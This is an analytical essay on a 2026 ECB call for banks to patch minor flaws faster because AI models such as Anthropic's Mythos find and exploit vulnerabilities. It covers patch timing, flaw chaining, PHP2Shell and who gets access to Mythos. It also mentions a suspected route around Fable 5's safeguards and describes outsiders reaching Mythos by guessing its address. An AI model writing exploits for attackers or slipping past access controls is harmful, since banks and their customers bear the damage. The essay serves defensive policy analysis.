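exposure = time to patch − time to exploit, and never less than zero.

| Bank installs the patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Exposure |
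|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 days | 69 days |
| 90 days | 1 day | 89 days |
| 30 days | 21 days | 9 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| 2 days | 21 days | none |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |

The faster exploit does the most damage to banks that used to patch just in time. A bank that had always patched within 20 days goes from no exposure to 19 days of it. Exposure more than triples for the bank on a 30-day cycle. The bank on a 90-day cycle is affected less, because it was already exposed for 69 days and is now exposed for 89.

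Elderson's argument is incomplete without a reason why banks that could live with 69 days of exposure to minor flaws couldn't live with 89. The answer probably lies in how likely anyone is to write an exploit at all, which the formula leaves out. Few experts would spend days or weeks on a minor flaw. But Xiao and colleagues measured a cost of roughly $2,000 per exploit for Mythos on Windows, and at that price many more flaws are worth an attacker's trouble. Banks had put flaws in the slow queue partly because they expected nobody to exploit them, which is now a much less safe assumption.

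The ESRB describes the change as a "collapse of defensive time buffers", referring to two buffers. The first comes before a flaw is published. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and withhold the details while it prepares a patch, often for as long as 90 days if the flaw is severe. (The 90-day cycle in the table is the bank's own and is unrelated.) The second came after publication, when an attacker still had to write an exploit and adapt it to a particular victim. Current models can reportedly do both in well under a day. The ESRB also expects the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks to shrink from weeks to hours.

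It concludes that there may be "unpatchable time windows", in which an organisation would have to develop, test and install a patch faster than an attacker can reverse-engineer it. The definition is slightly off. An attacker can't reverse-engineer a patch until it is released, so normally only the time spent testing and installing it counts. For a core banking system, those steps could easily take longer than the few hours an attacker might need, which would make some exposure unavoidable.

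Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. CERT-EU cites an estimate from Google's *M-Trends 2026* that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released. At that average, a bank that patches in two days is exposed for nine days, and a bank that patches in 90 is exposed for 97. Prompt patching still removes most of the exposure, but it can't remove the first week. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't show how many minor flaws they never touched.

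### How small flaws add up

Chaining is a separate reason to fix minor flaws, and here the number of open flaws matters more than how long each stays open. The smallest chain is a pair, and n unpatched minor flaws form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Again with invented numbers, 40 open flaws form 780 pairs and 20 form 190, so fixing half the flaws removes about three-quarters of the pairs. The effect is larger for chains of three, because 40 flaws form 9,880 groups of three and 20 form 1,140.

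These counts are upper limits. Most pairs are useless to an attacker, because the two flaws are on machines that cannot reach each other or because the first doesn't give him what he needs for the second. Which flaws a bank fixes therefore matters as well as how many. Suppose 5 of the 40 flaws let a stranger in and the other 35 only help someone already inside. An attacker who needs one of each has 5 × 35 = 175 pairs to choose from. Fixing the five entry flaws eliminates all 175 pairs, while fixing 20 of the inside flaws leaves 75.

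So the danger of chaining may be as much a reason to fix the right few flaws first as a reason to fix everything. But fixing a few first assumes that attackers have to come in through one of those five flaws, and many use a stolen password instead. It also assumes that the bank knows what an attacker could do with each flaw. When Elderson spoke, euro-area banks could not use Mythos, as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks could, to see which of their small bugs combined into something serious. A bank that cannot tell which small flaws are dangerous together has some reason to fix more of them than it otherwise would. This is perhaps the best defence of Elderson's advice, although he did not make it himself.

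### The case against fixing everything at once

One objection to prompt fixing is that banks do not have enough people. The ESRB points out that each vulnerability currently needs its own assessment of the dangers of both the flaw and the repair. This works when serious flaws are rare. If AI models find many of them, they may occupy the whole team, and minor flaws will wait even longer. CERT-EU gives an example of such an overload outside banking. In April 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, stopped taking new submissions to its programme for open-source software because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who had to check the reports and fix the flaws.

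Elderson's advice would add to banks' repair work, since they would find more flaws and put off fewer of them. CERT-EU warns that AI tools can report flaws that do not exist, misjudge how serious a flaw is, or suggest patches that cause new problems. A defender has to check every finding and get every repair right, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works. When the flaw is in software a bank has bought, the bank often cannot repair it, but it can report the flaw to the maker and restrict access to the system while it waits for a fix.

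Updates can also cause failures. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 500 disrupts something important. A bank that makes 200 separate changes a year can expect one disruption every two and a half years. If it installs patches individually instead of in batches, and so makes 2,000 changes a year, it can expect four disruptions a year. The real rate will vary widely between systems. Small changes are easier to undo than large ones, so the comparison somewhat overstates the harm from frequent patching, but less testing would raise the failure rate.

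The best-known failure of this kind came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The ESRB calls it the largest operational incident to date and reports estimates that it cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. But it is a slightly misleading warning against quick patching, because the update was a routine file that defined the suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's software should look for, not a fix for a vulnerability. Customers received it automatically and had no chance to test it. It was so destructive because it reached nearly everyone at once. Had CrowdStrike sent it to a small group of machines first, it would probably have noticed the fault within minutes. Updating in stages leaves a bank exposed for some extra hours or days, which is short compared with a 90-day wait.

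Old systems are harder to fix. Banks still run software that its makers no longer support, so there may be no patch to install. According to the ESRB, such systems are hard to secure because their designers often did not have security in mind. A bank can isolate or replace them, but it cannot replace them "right away".

The ESRB reduces all this to four options, each with its own cost:

- The bank can patch quickly and put the stability of its systems at risk.
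- It can assess and test first, and leave known flaws open in the meantime.
- It can rank flaws by risk, knowing that the less severe ones will stay open for a long time and that attackers might chain them.
- It can adopt some other approach and risk being too slow with severe flaws.

The last of these is too vague to be much of an option. Elderson effectively chooses the first in his sentence about minor flaws, because of the drawback the ESRB attributes to the third. The ESRB doesn't recommend any of them. A bank would probably choose differently for different systems, patching staff laptops quickly and testing patches before installing them on the payment system, but the list doesn't really allow for that.

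A bank can also block attacks before it repairs the flaw, which makes the choice somewhat easier. CERT-EU recommends temporary protections when a bank cannot patch immediately. The bank can block the kind of request that would trigger the flaw, cut the affected machine off from the rest of the network, or limit who may use it. A company that manages request filters for its customers can often update them within hours. The Department for Education's rule for critical issues similarly allows 24 hours to reduce the danger and 14 days to remove it. This approach gives a bank time for testing, provided somebody understands the flaw well enough to block it.

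### "Risk-based" or "right away"

Elderson described the flaws that need quick action as those that banks typically patch in longer cycles, which covers the whole category of minor flaws. This counts against reading "once thought minor" to mean that he wanted quick action only on flaws that turn out not to be minor, although that reading would ease the tension between his two expressions.

No other authority went quite as far as Elderson. CERT-EU, to which he referred banks, wants organisations to keep all their software up to date and to patch anything facing the internet without delay. Its most specific target, "within days, not weeks", applies only to critical vulnerabilities on exposed systems. It also says responsible patching involves testing, staged installation and a plan for undoing the patch, and that a bank cannot safely skip these steps.

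The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had given similar advice on 1 May. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as AI exposes decades of neglected flaws. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that organisations should start with the technology at the edge of their networks and work inwards, first to cloud systems and then to machines on their own premises. They should turn on any automatic updates that do not interrupt the service. Elsewhere, they should plan for frequent patching, accept some disruption, and prioritise updates by risk. Old systems that no longer get patches need to be brought back into support or replaced.

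The NCSC's general guidance is closer to Elderson's view in one respect, because it recommends updating by default, which means installing every update as soon as possible and ideally automatically. According to the technology news site The Stack, the guidance suggests five days for routine updates to internet-facing services and a week for operating systems and applications, with testing and a phased rollout. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* mentions an exception for safety-critical systems. A bank that installs every update within a week doesn't need to argue about which flaws are minor. This is probably the most workable version of what Elderson wanted for ordinary software such as browsers and office programs, but it is less workable for the systems that keep accounts and make payments, where a failed update could do as much harm as an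 attack.

British financial authorities were more explicit about that danger. In a joint statement on frontier AI models in May, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury said they want firms to assess, rank and repair vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". They added that the statement introduces no new expectations.

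Eight weeks after the interview, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, set out the ECB's formal position in a letter to the banks' chief executives. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asks banks to "accelerate vulnerability and patch management at scale". But she does not mention minor flaws or say that banks must fix everything right away. An annex recommends procedures that allow "rapid, risk-based remediation while maintaining operational stability", so that banks can give priority to emergency changes, critical fixes, internet-facing systems and critical internal ones. It recommends that banks start at the edge of the network, then move on to cloud systems and those on their own premises. The NCSC recommends the same order, and the letter lists the NCSC's patch-wave advice among its references.

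According to the annex, banks may need more staff to patch faster, and they should write the new speeds into their contracts with technology suppliers. They should also review the limits they set on their own risks, including how often they patch. Buch offers the individual measures "for consideration", which is much milder than Elderson's "must".

The letter is a better guide for banks than the interview. It keeps Elderson's main point, that the old cycles are too slow, but drops the part that a bank with limited staff could not have carried out. The difference doesn't show that the ECB changed its mind, because Elderson had already said "risk-based" and a letter to more than a hundred different banks has to allow them some flexibility.

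Ranking flaws has a weakness that Elderson's rule avoids. A common method is to start with the flaws that attackers are known to be using. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for instance, recommends the catalogue of such flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has used it against a victim. When weeks passed between the first attacks and widespread ones, a bank that waited for the entry could usually still fix the flaw in time. If the gap is now hours, as the ESRB expects, the entry may come too late. Banks would do better to treat the catalogue as a list of what they must fix, without assuming that other flaws can wait.

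### The PHP patches of October 2026

The first large test of emergency patching after the interview came in the autumn and involved two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run his own code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits using models from OpenAI and Google, so neither the discovery nor the alarm depended on Mythos.

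The researchers and PHP's developers had planned to publish the details and the patches together. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the details leaked first. PHP released its patches on 21 October, at an hour it had announced in advance. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the patches, and says that mass activity followed shortly after their release. Amazon recorded that first attempt on MadPot, its network of decoy systems that attract attackers.

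By the formula, the time to exploit was minus four days. A bank that installed the patch within hours had been exposed for four days, and one on a 30-day cycle would have been exposed for 34. It is doubtful that temporary protection helped. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the advice from those days, including two settings changes meant to reduce the risk. In reply to a similar suggestion, a PHP core developer said the only remedy was to patch or upgrade. Some operators took their websites offline until they could do so, which blocked both attackers and ordinary users.

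Installing the patch could also be difficult. PHP published fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers ran older ones. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version or get a repaired package from another supplier. Upgrading is more likely to break a website than installing a small patch. Some owners may not have known they were running PHP. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat were among the companies that published notices about the flaws, and that suppliers were still checking their products the day after the release.

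The outcome was milder than many had feared. On 26 October CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, but Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, found the next day that the extent of successful attacks was unclear and that mass exploitation did not appear to have happened. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes worldwide patching, which must have removed many of the easiest targets. But six days is too short a time to tell whether the fast response limited the attacks, whether attackers found the flaws harder to use than expected, or whether they got in quietly and waited.

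The episode is useful but limited evidence for Elderson's advice. It shows that a bank may have no safe interval at all, and that an organisation able to patch within a day is much better off than one that needs a month. It does not show that attackers had reverse-engineered the patches, because the leak gave them another source. It also provides almost no evidence about minor flaws, because both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10. A bank that ranked its flaws by risk would have put them at the top of its list and acted on the same day as a bank that fixed everything at once.

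PHP's developers were also selective about which flaws they patched urgently. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code and would get no emergency patch. Even in the week of the emergency, a bank that wanted to fix this flaw right away had no patch to install.

### The outages of November 2026

Outages the following month may be an example of the opposite danger, that hurried patching can cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November, they hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up* (Associated Press, November 2026) connected them with AI only indirectly, through organisations' hurry to patch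 flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such hurried patching.

That is a single case, which an official explained only briefly, with no technical account of what went wrong. It is not enough evidence to blame faster patching for the whole series, or for the outage at JPMorgan Chase in particular. But the NSA has more security expertise than almost any bank, so if hurried patching could interrupt its systems, a bank that patches faster should expect some interruptions too.

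## Access to Mythos and what banks could do without it

Elderson was right that a bank without Mythos still had plenty to do. It could find and repair many flaws with tools already on the market, and much of what the US banks with access fixed that spring was fairly ordinary. But no substitute could fully show a bank which of its flaws an attacker with Mythos would find. Euro-area banks still had no access in July 2026, and no later public report seems to name one that has gained it.

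### Access in April and May

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named when it announced Project Glasswing, but a source cited in *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026) said that Bank of America had also taken part from the start. By 12 May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley had access to Mythos too, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026).

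Anthropic had meant to include European banks early on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quotes Pip White, the company's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, as promising on 16 April that British financial institutions would get access "in the next week". Five days later, people familiar with the plans told Azhar and colleagues that European banks would get the model soon. One expected this within days, and another thought it might take weeks because Anthropic first had to check that it could extend access securely.

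German officials also pressed for access. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". In the same speech, reported in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), he called for preventing its misuse. Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reports that Michael Theurer, who is responsible for banking supervision at the Bundesbank, wanted Europe to make an official request for access.

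Others in Europe were less insistent. Deutsche Bank chief executive Christian Sewing said that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was "right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Three European supervisory sources told Reuters in April that supervisors were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos under existing procedures. Elderson spoke of an "urgent situation" only about three weeks later.

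European banks did not get the promised access. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* attributes this to the US government, which reportedly intervened after weeks of talks between Anthropic and the banks because it feared that advanced hacking capabilities would spread too widely abroad. The article places the launch of Project Glasswing after this intervention, but Anthropic had announced the programme on 7 April, so its chronology is unreliable. Such an intervention would still be consistent with what the government did in June.

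European authorities were to get a description of the danger rather than access to the model. Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, through its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey.

On 13 May, Elderson said in the ECB interview that Anthropic had made Mythos available only to a limited number of organisations in the United States. This was nearly correct. Euro-area banks had no access, but the UK's AISI had been testing the model since April, and a Dutch news report from June describes the first fifty or so organisations as "mainly" American.

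### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in the programme. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. The company chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

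Anthropic did not publish the names of the new partners. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of countries from the Financial Times that includes Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (Dastin, 2026) adds that the new group included government organisations. Anthropic singled out power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but not banking, perhaps because the first group already had several banks, though these were American.

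Two new members still matter to European banks. Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed on 4 June that it was getting access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). The Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported the same of SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received an offer of access that week. A European bank could therefore expect some of the shared systems it uses to become safer, although its own software would remain untested with Mythos.

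### The American export order

The US government stopped part of the expansion soon after it began. In June Anthropic had introduced two newer models, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for general use. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safety filters.

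On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company cut off all users. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026).

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that early testers could still use the older model, Mythos Preview, and names two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, that confirmed it. ENISA, however, lost its chance to use Mythos within about ten days of receiving the offer.

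In late June the government relaxed the order and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a first group of American organisations. Bove counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in this group, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions only a small group of cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

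Under the settlement, according to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The term is a bit dramatic for an eighteen-day interruption, but a bank that had built its security testing around Mythos 5 would have lost the model for that time and had no say in when access resumed.

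### Which euro-area banks have access

Euro-area banks still did not have access to Mythos after the order was lifted. On 7 July, Canepa described them as "currently excluded" in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. A week later, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that British banks did not have it either, three months after White had promised they would get it within a week.

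ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models. Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA can study what Mythos does and warn others about it, but it can't examine a bank's private software unless the bank provides it.

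By early December 2026, no euro-area lender was publicly known to have access to Mythos. Some may have undisclosed access, because Anthropic does not name all its partners and banks have reasons to keep quiet about their security testing. Euroclear is a partial exception because its group includes a licensed bank, but that bank settles trades and holds securities for other institutions rather than lending to households and firms.

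"Lack of access" has had a narrower meaning since July, because any euro-area bank can now use Fable, which has much the same abilities as Mythos but stricter filters. A bank without Mythos still lacks a version that will do everything its security team might want. A bank's request for an exploit against its own payment system looks much like an attacker's request, and Anthropic admitted in June that it is hard to make safeguards both strong and precise enough to tell defensive from destructive uses. So Fable is probably more useful for finding and repairing flaws than for proving that someone could exploit them.

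### The argument that banks should act anyway

Elderson said that lack of access was no excuse for inaction and that it made action "even more critical". His reasoning seems to rest on three premises:

1. Attackers will not wait for euro-area banks to get Mythos.
2. Banks can do much of the defensive work without it.
3. A bank that cannot test itself with Mythos has more reason to strengthen its defences.

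Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Even if it takes longer, a bank that prepares early will have wasted little effort, because ordinary attackers also exploit unrepaired flaws.

The third premise is true of some measures and doubtful for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker with Mythos could exploit 100 flaws in a bank's systems. A bank with Mythos repairs 80 of them, leaving 20, while a bank without it uses weaker tools and repairs 50, leaving 50. Both then divide their networks into sealed-off parts, which makes half of the remaining flaws useless to an attacker. That is 10 flaws at the first bank and 25 at the second, so the same measure blocks two and a half times as many flaws at the bank without access. The same reasoning applies to other protections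 that work whichever flaw the attacker uses, such as watching for intruders and limiting what each account can do.

This reasoning applies less easily to searching for flaws. A bank without Mythos has more flaws left to find, but it also finds fewer for each hour or euro it spends. Whether it should search more than a bank with access depends on which effect is larger. The third premise gives only moderate support to Elderson's request that banks "redouble their efforts" to identify flaws. The case for more searching depends mainly on the second premise, and so on how good the available tools are.

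### What the available tools could find

Banks without Mythos could use several other AI tools. Anthropic sold Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan a program's source code and suggest patches. By June the newest public model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered trusted security teams, on request, the software it had built to help Glasswing's members search faster. In May, OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 for analysing code, testing systems and simulating attacks. Payment Expert describes it as a close replacement for Mythos. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 could also complete the simulated attack on a company network, though less often than Mythos.

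Mythos's lead over public models was largest in exploiting vulnerabilities and a good deal smaller in finding them, which is less discouraging for defenders than the headlines suggested. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos caused only about twice as many of the less severe crashes as Opus 4.6. The British government was referring to attacks when it wrote to Anthropic in April, after AISI's tests, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before, Reuters reported.

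This difference matters because an attacker has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while a bank that finds a flaw in its own program can repair it without proving that anyone could have used it. So the public models were closest to Mythos in the skill defenders need most, finding flaws, and this is probably the best support for Elderson's second premise.

Price narrows the gap further. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives the price of Mythos as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Reuters notes that this was exactly five times the price of Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best widely available model. If a public model at a fifth of the price finds a bit under half as many faults with the same number of tokens, it finds roughly twice as many per dollar. The public model's advantage shrinks as the bank spends more, because repeated searches find the same faults. It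 also disappears for the most serious crashes in Anthropic's test, which only Mythos produced.

Large banks could afford to use Mythos. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. At Anthropic's prices, these would cost between $2,500, if all were input, and $12,500, if all were output. A bank with more than €30 billion in assets could pay for many such attempts. The price is a more serious problem for small banks, even if Anthropic would give them access.

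Claude Security and similar tools need the source code, which a bank has for open-source software and the programs it wrote, but often not for products it buys. For those products, it depends on the maker, which may be a Glasswing member. Weaker models also seem to raise more false alarms, which take time from the people who should be making repairs. None of the published comparisons used a bank's own systems, where decades-old programs connect to new ones, so a bank would have to try a public model to find out how well it works there.

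### What US banks found and repaired

The best available evidence of what a European bank might have found comes from the US banks with access. Citing several unnamed sources, Reuters reported on 12 May, the day before the interview appeared, that Mythos had flagged scores of weaknesses at these banks, leading to urgent repairs and software upgrades. One source with knowledge of the findings described several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities ranked low to moderate, all of which needed fixing. Reuters does not reconcile the two figures. The scores may have been the urgent cases, or the sources may have been talking about different banks.

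Several sources said the model was expert at combining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, which had set off a rush to check that software was up to date. Banks were taking days to patch some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks, and two sources said the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often. Elderson recommended something close to this faster patching the next day. Part of his advice may have come from the report, though he didn't cite it.

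Mythos also put pressure on banks to replace old technology nearing the end of its support. A European bank could act on this without an AI model by listing its software, noting which products would soon stop getting patches, and replacing or isolating them. In general terms, it could just as easily use the finding that small flaws combine.

Fixing the flaws took more effort than finding them. According to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*, the largest banks set up internal teams to sort and patch what the model had flagged, and regulators suspended cybersecurity examinations to give banks time for patching. In June, Anthropic also described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. A euro-area bank without Mythos could still prepare for this work by training staff, speeding up its tests and deciding who may approve an urgent change. It would then be able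 to handle the flaws the model found if it got access later.

Organizations with access to Mythos still had to learn how to get results from it. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, a launch partner, told Reuters that his team spent an entire weekend working out how to use the model before looking for any flaws, and had to build "a whole methodology" around it. A bank that had already learned to run other models on its code and check their findings would have had less to work out.

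One source told Reuters that smaller banks lacked the "processing power" to use Mythos. This is puzzling because customers use the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it doesn't run on the banks' own computers. The source may have meant that smaller banks lacked the staff and equipment to handle the results.

Reuters reported that large US banks with access to Mythos were already sharing data on their findings with smaller banks. But American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that a nondisclosure agreement had kept findings inside Project Glasswing since its launch. Anthropic reportedly dropped the agreement only in May, after which members could inform regulators, other banks, the maintainers of open-source software and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had objected to any contract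 that stopped an organisation from "warning others". The agreement may explain why Elderson suggested watching the "shifting priorities" of banks with Mythos, even though their findings would have been far more useful.

Even complete openness would have helped other banks only in part. If JPMorganChase finds a flaw in a database product, every bank that uses the same version benefits from knowing, but if the flaw is in a program its own staff wrote, a bank in Milan learns only what kind of mistake to look for. The same is true of errors in how a bank has connected its systems. These differ from bank to bank, and an attacker can often use them as easily as a flaw in the code.

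### The case for access

Theurer told Reuters in April that German banks were acutely aware of the threat, but without the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Elderson's argument does not resolve this objection to relying on substitutes, and perhaps could not, because a bank can work hard with other tools and still not know what it has missed.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that Mythos finds 80% of the flaws it could exploit and a public tool finds 50% of them. A bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains one such flaw, and its search finds nothing. If it searched with Mythos, that chance falls to about 17%. If it used the public tool, the chance falls only to about 33%. The bank with the public tool may then wrongly stop searching, even though a flaw is twice as likely to remain as it would be after a search with Mythos.

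Nagel was concerned about competition. If American banks can test themselves with Mythos and their European rivals can't, the Americans may become safer at lower cost and may be able to tell their clients so. The ESRB warned in July that unequal access could last. According to Canepa, the ESRB's scenarios included a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks and runs on companies or countries that people see as less secure. Harder work on security would only partly help, because depositors who read that a bank lacks a tool its competitors have can't check how well it has patched its systems.

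ActuIA's *AI & Banks* criticises the supervisors more directly, for pressing banks "without holding the lever" they ask banks to use. It correctly points out that DORA gives neither banks nor authorities any right to a foreign company's model. But the criticism is partly misdirected, because Elderson asked banks to use the tools they had, not Mythos. It applies better to the ECB's own position. The ECB was setting expectations about a danger it could not examine itself, and it could not offer banks the most direct way of checking whether they had met those expectations.

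There was also a reasonable case for keeping access narrow, which Sewing accepted even though his own bank was among those left out. Each additional user is another place where an attacker could steal or misuse access. Nagel wanted to prevent misuse and admit all relevant institutions, but these aims conflict unless someone checks new users carefully. Anthropic's security requirements for new members were an attempt to do this. They do not explain why large euro-area banks, which already protect payment systems and the data of millions of customers, would have failed such a check when several American banks had passed it.

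Theurer and Elderson were mostly answering different questions. Theurer addressed what a bank can know without Mythos, and Elderson addressed what it should do in the meantime. Both can be right, since a bank may lack exact knowledge and still have to act. Elderson called the lack of access unfortunate, and Lagarde had called it a disadvantage. Nagel argued for wider access while sitting on the ECB's Governing Council. Nobody on the European side seems to have claimed that banks should wait for Mythos, or that they would be just as safe without it.

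The two views lead to different standards for judging a bank after an attack. If the attacker got in through software that had been unsupported for years, or through a flaw that a public model would have found, the bank could not blame its lack of Mythos. But it would be unfair to treat the bank as negligent if the attacker combined several obscure flaws in a way that only Mythos had been able to discover. Elderson's statement rules out the excuse in the first case. Applying it to every case would go too far, but he said only that lacking Mythos was no excuse for inaction.

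The export order supported Elderson's advice to get on with other tools, because it showed that a European bank needs defences that keep working when an American model disappears. But it also weakened that advice, because many of those tools are American too and the order covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5. Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI, concluded that Britain urgently needed AI capabilities of its own. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, and several other European institutions are helping the French company Mistral to develop a model for cybersecurity. If the model is good enough, European banks will depend less on decisions in Washington. Until then they have to manage with public models that may be withdrawn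 at short notice and with older methods that don't depend on AI.

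## How fast similar capabilities spread and what attacks followed

Elderson was right that Mythos would not stay exceptional for long. On the day he spoke, the public could already use an OpenAI model that was nearly as good at hacking, though it had safeguards against misuse. Models that people can download and run without a company's supervision took longer to catch up, and by November they seem to have done so only on the easier tests. How attackers used these models is much less clear. By early December 2026, no euro-area bank appeared to have publicly reported a serious attack traced to Mythos or a similar model. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, but how much AI contributed to the theft is debatable.

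### The meaning of "more broadly accessible"

In the ECB interview, Elderson said there would be only a short time, perhaps a very short time, before the capabilities became "more broadly accessible". He gave no date, so only a long delay could have proved him wrong. "More broadly accessible" also covers several different situations. A company may share a capable model only with chosen partners, or offer it to the public with safeguards, such as filters that block requests to write an exploit. Or criminals may be able to use the capabilities freely, because they have found a way around the safeguards or because the model has none.

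Elderson was probably most worried about criminals. Model release dates are known, but nobody can observe when criminals first get good use out of a model. He spoke on day 36, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | Outsiders get into Mythos | A small private group |
| About 16 | About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
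| 30 | 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders |
| 66 at the latest | By 12 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public, with filters (interrupted until 1 July) |
| 76 | 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders |
| About 120 | August | Chinese models match Mythos on simpler cyber tests | Often anyone who downloads them |

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

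A few people outside Project Glasswing reportedly got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. The users belonged to a private Discord chat group, and one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. They guessed the model's online address from what they knew of the company's habits, partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The Next Web adds that the group, which collects information about unreleased models, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers.

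The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, so the direct harm was probably small. As far as anyone has reported, it only gained access to a running copy of the model, which Anthropic or its supplier could cut off. Stealing the model itself would have been far worse, because nobody could then have cut off the group's access.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. If, for illustration, each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000. Giving Mythos to many more banks would increase this risk.

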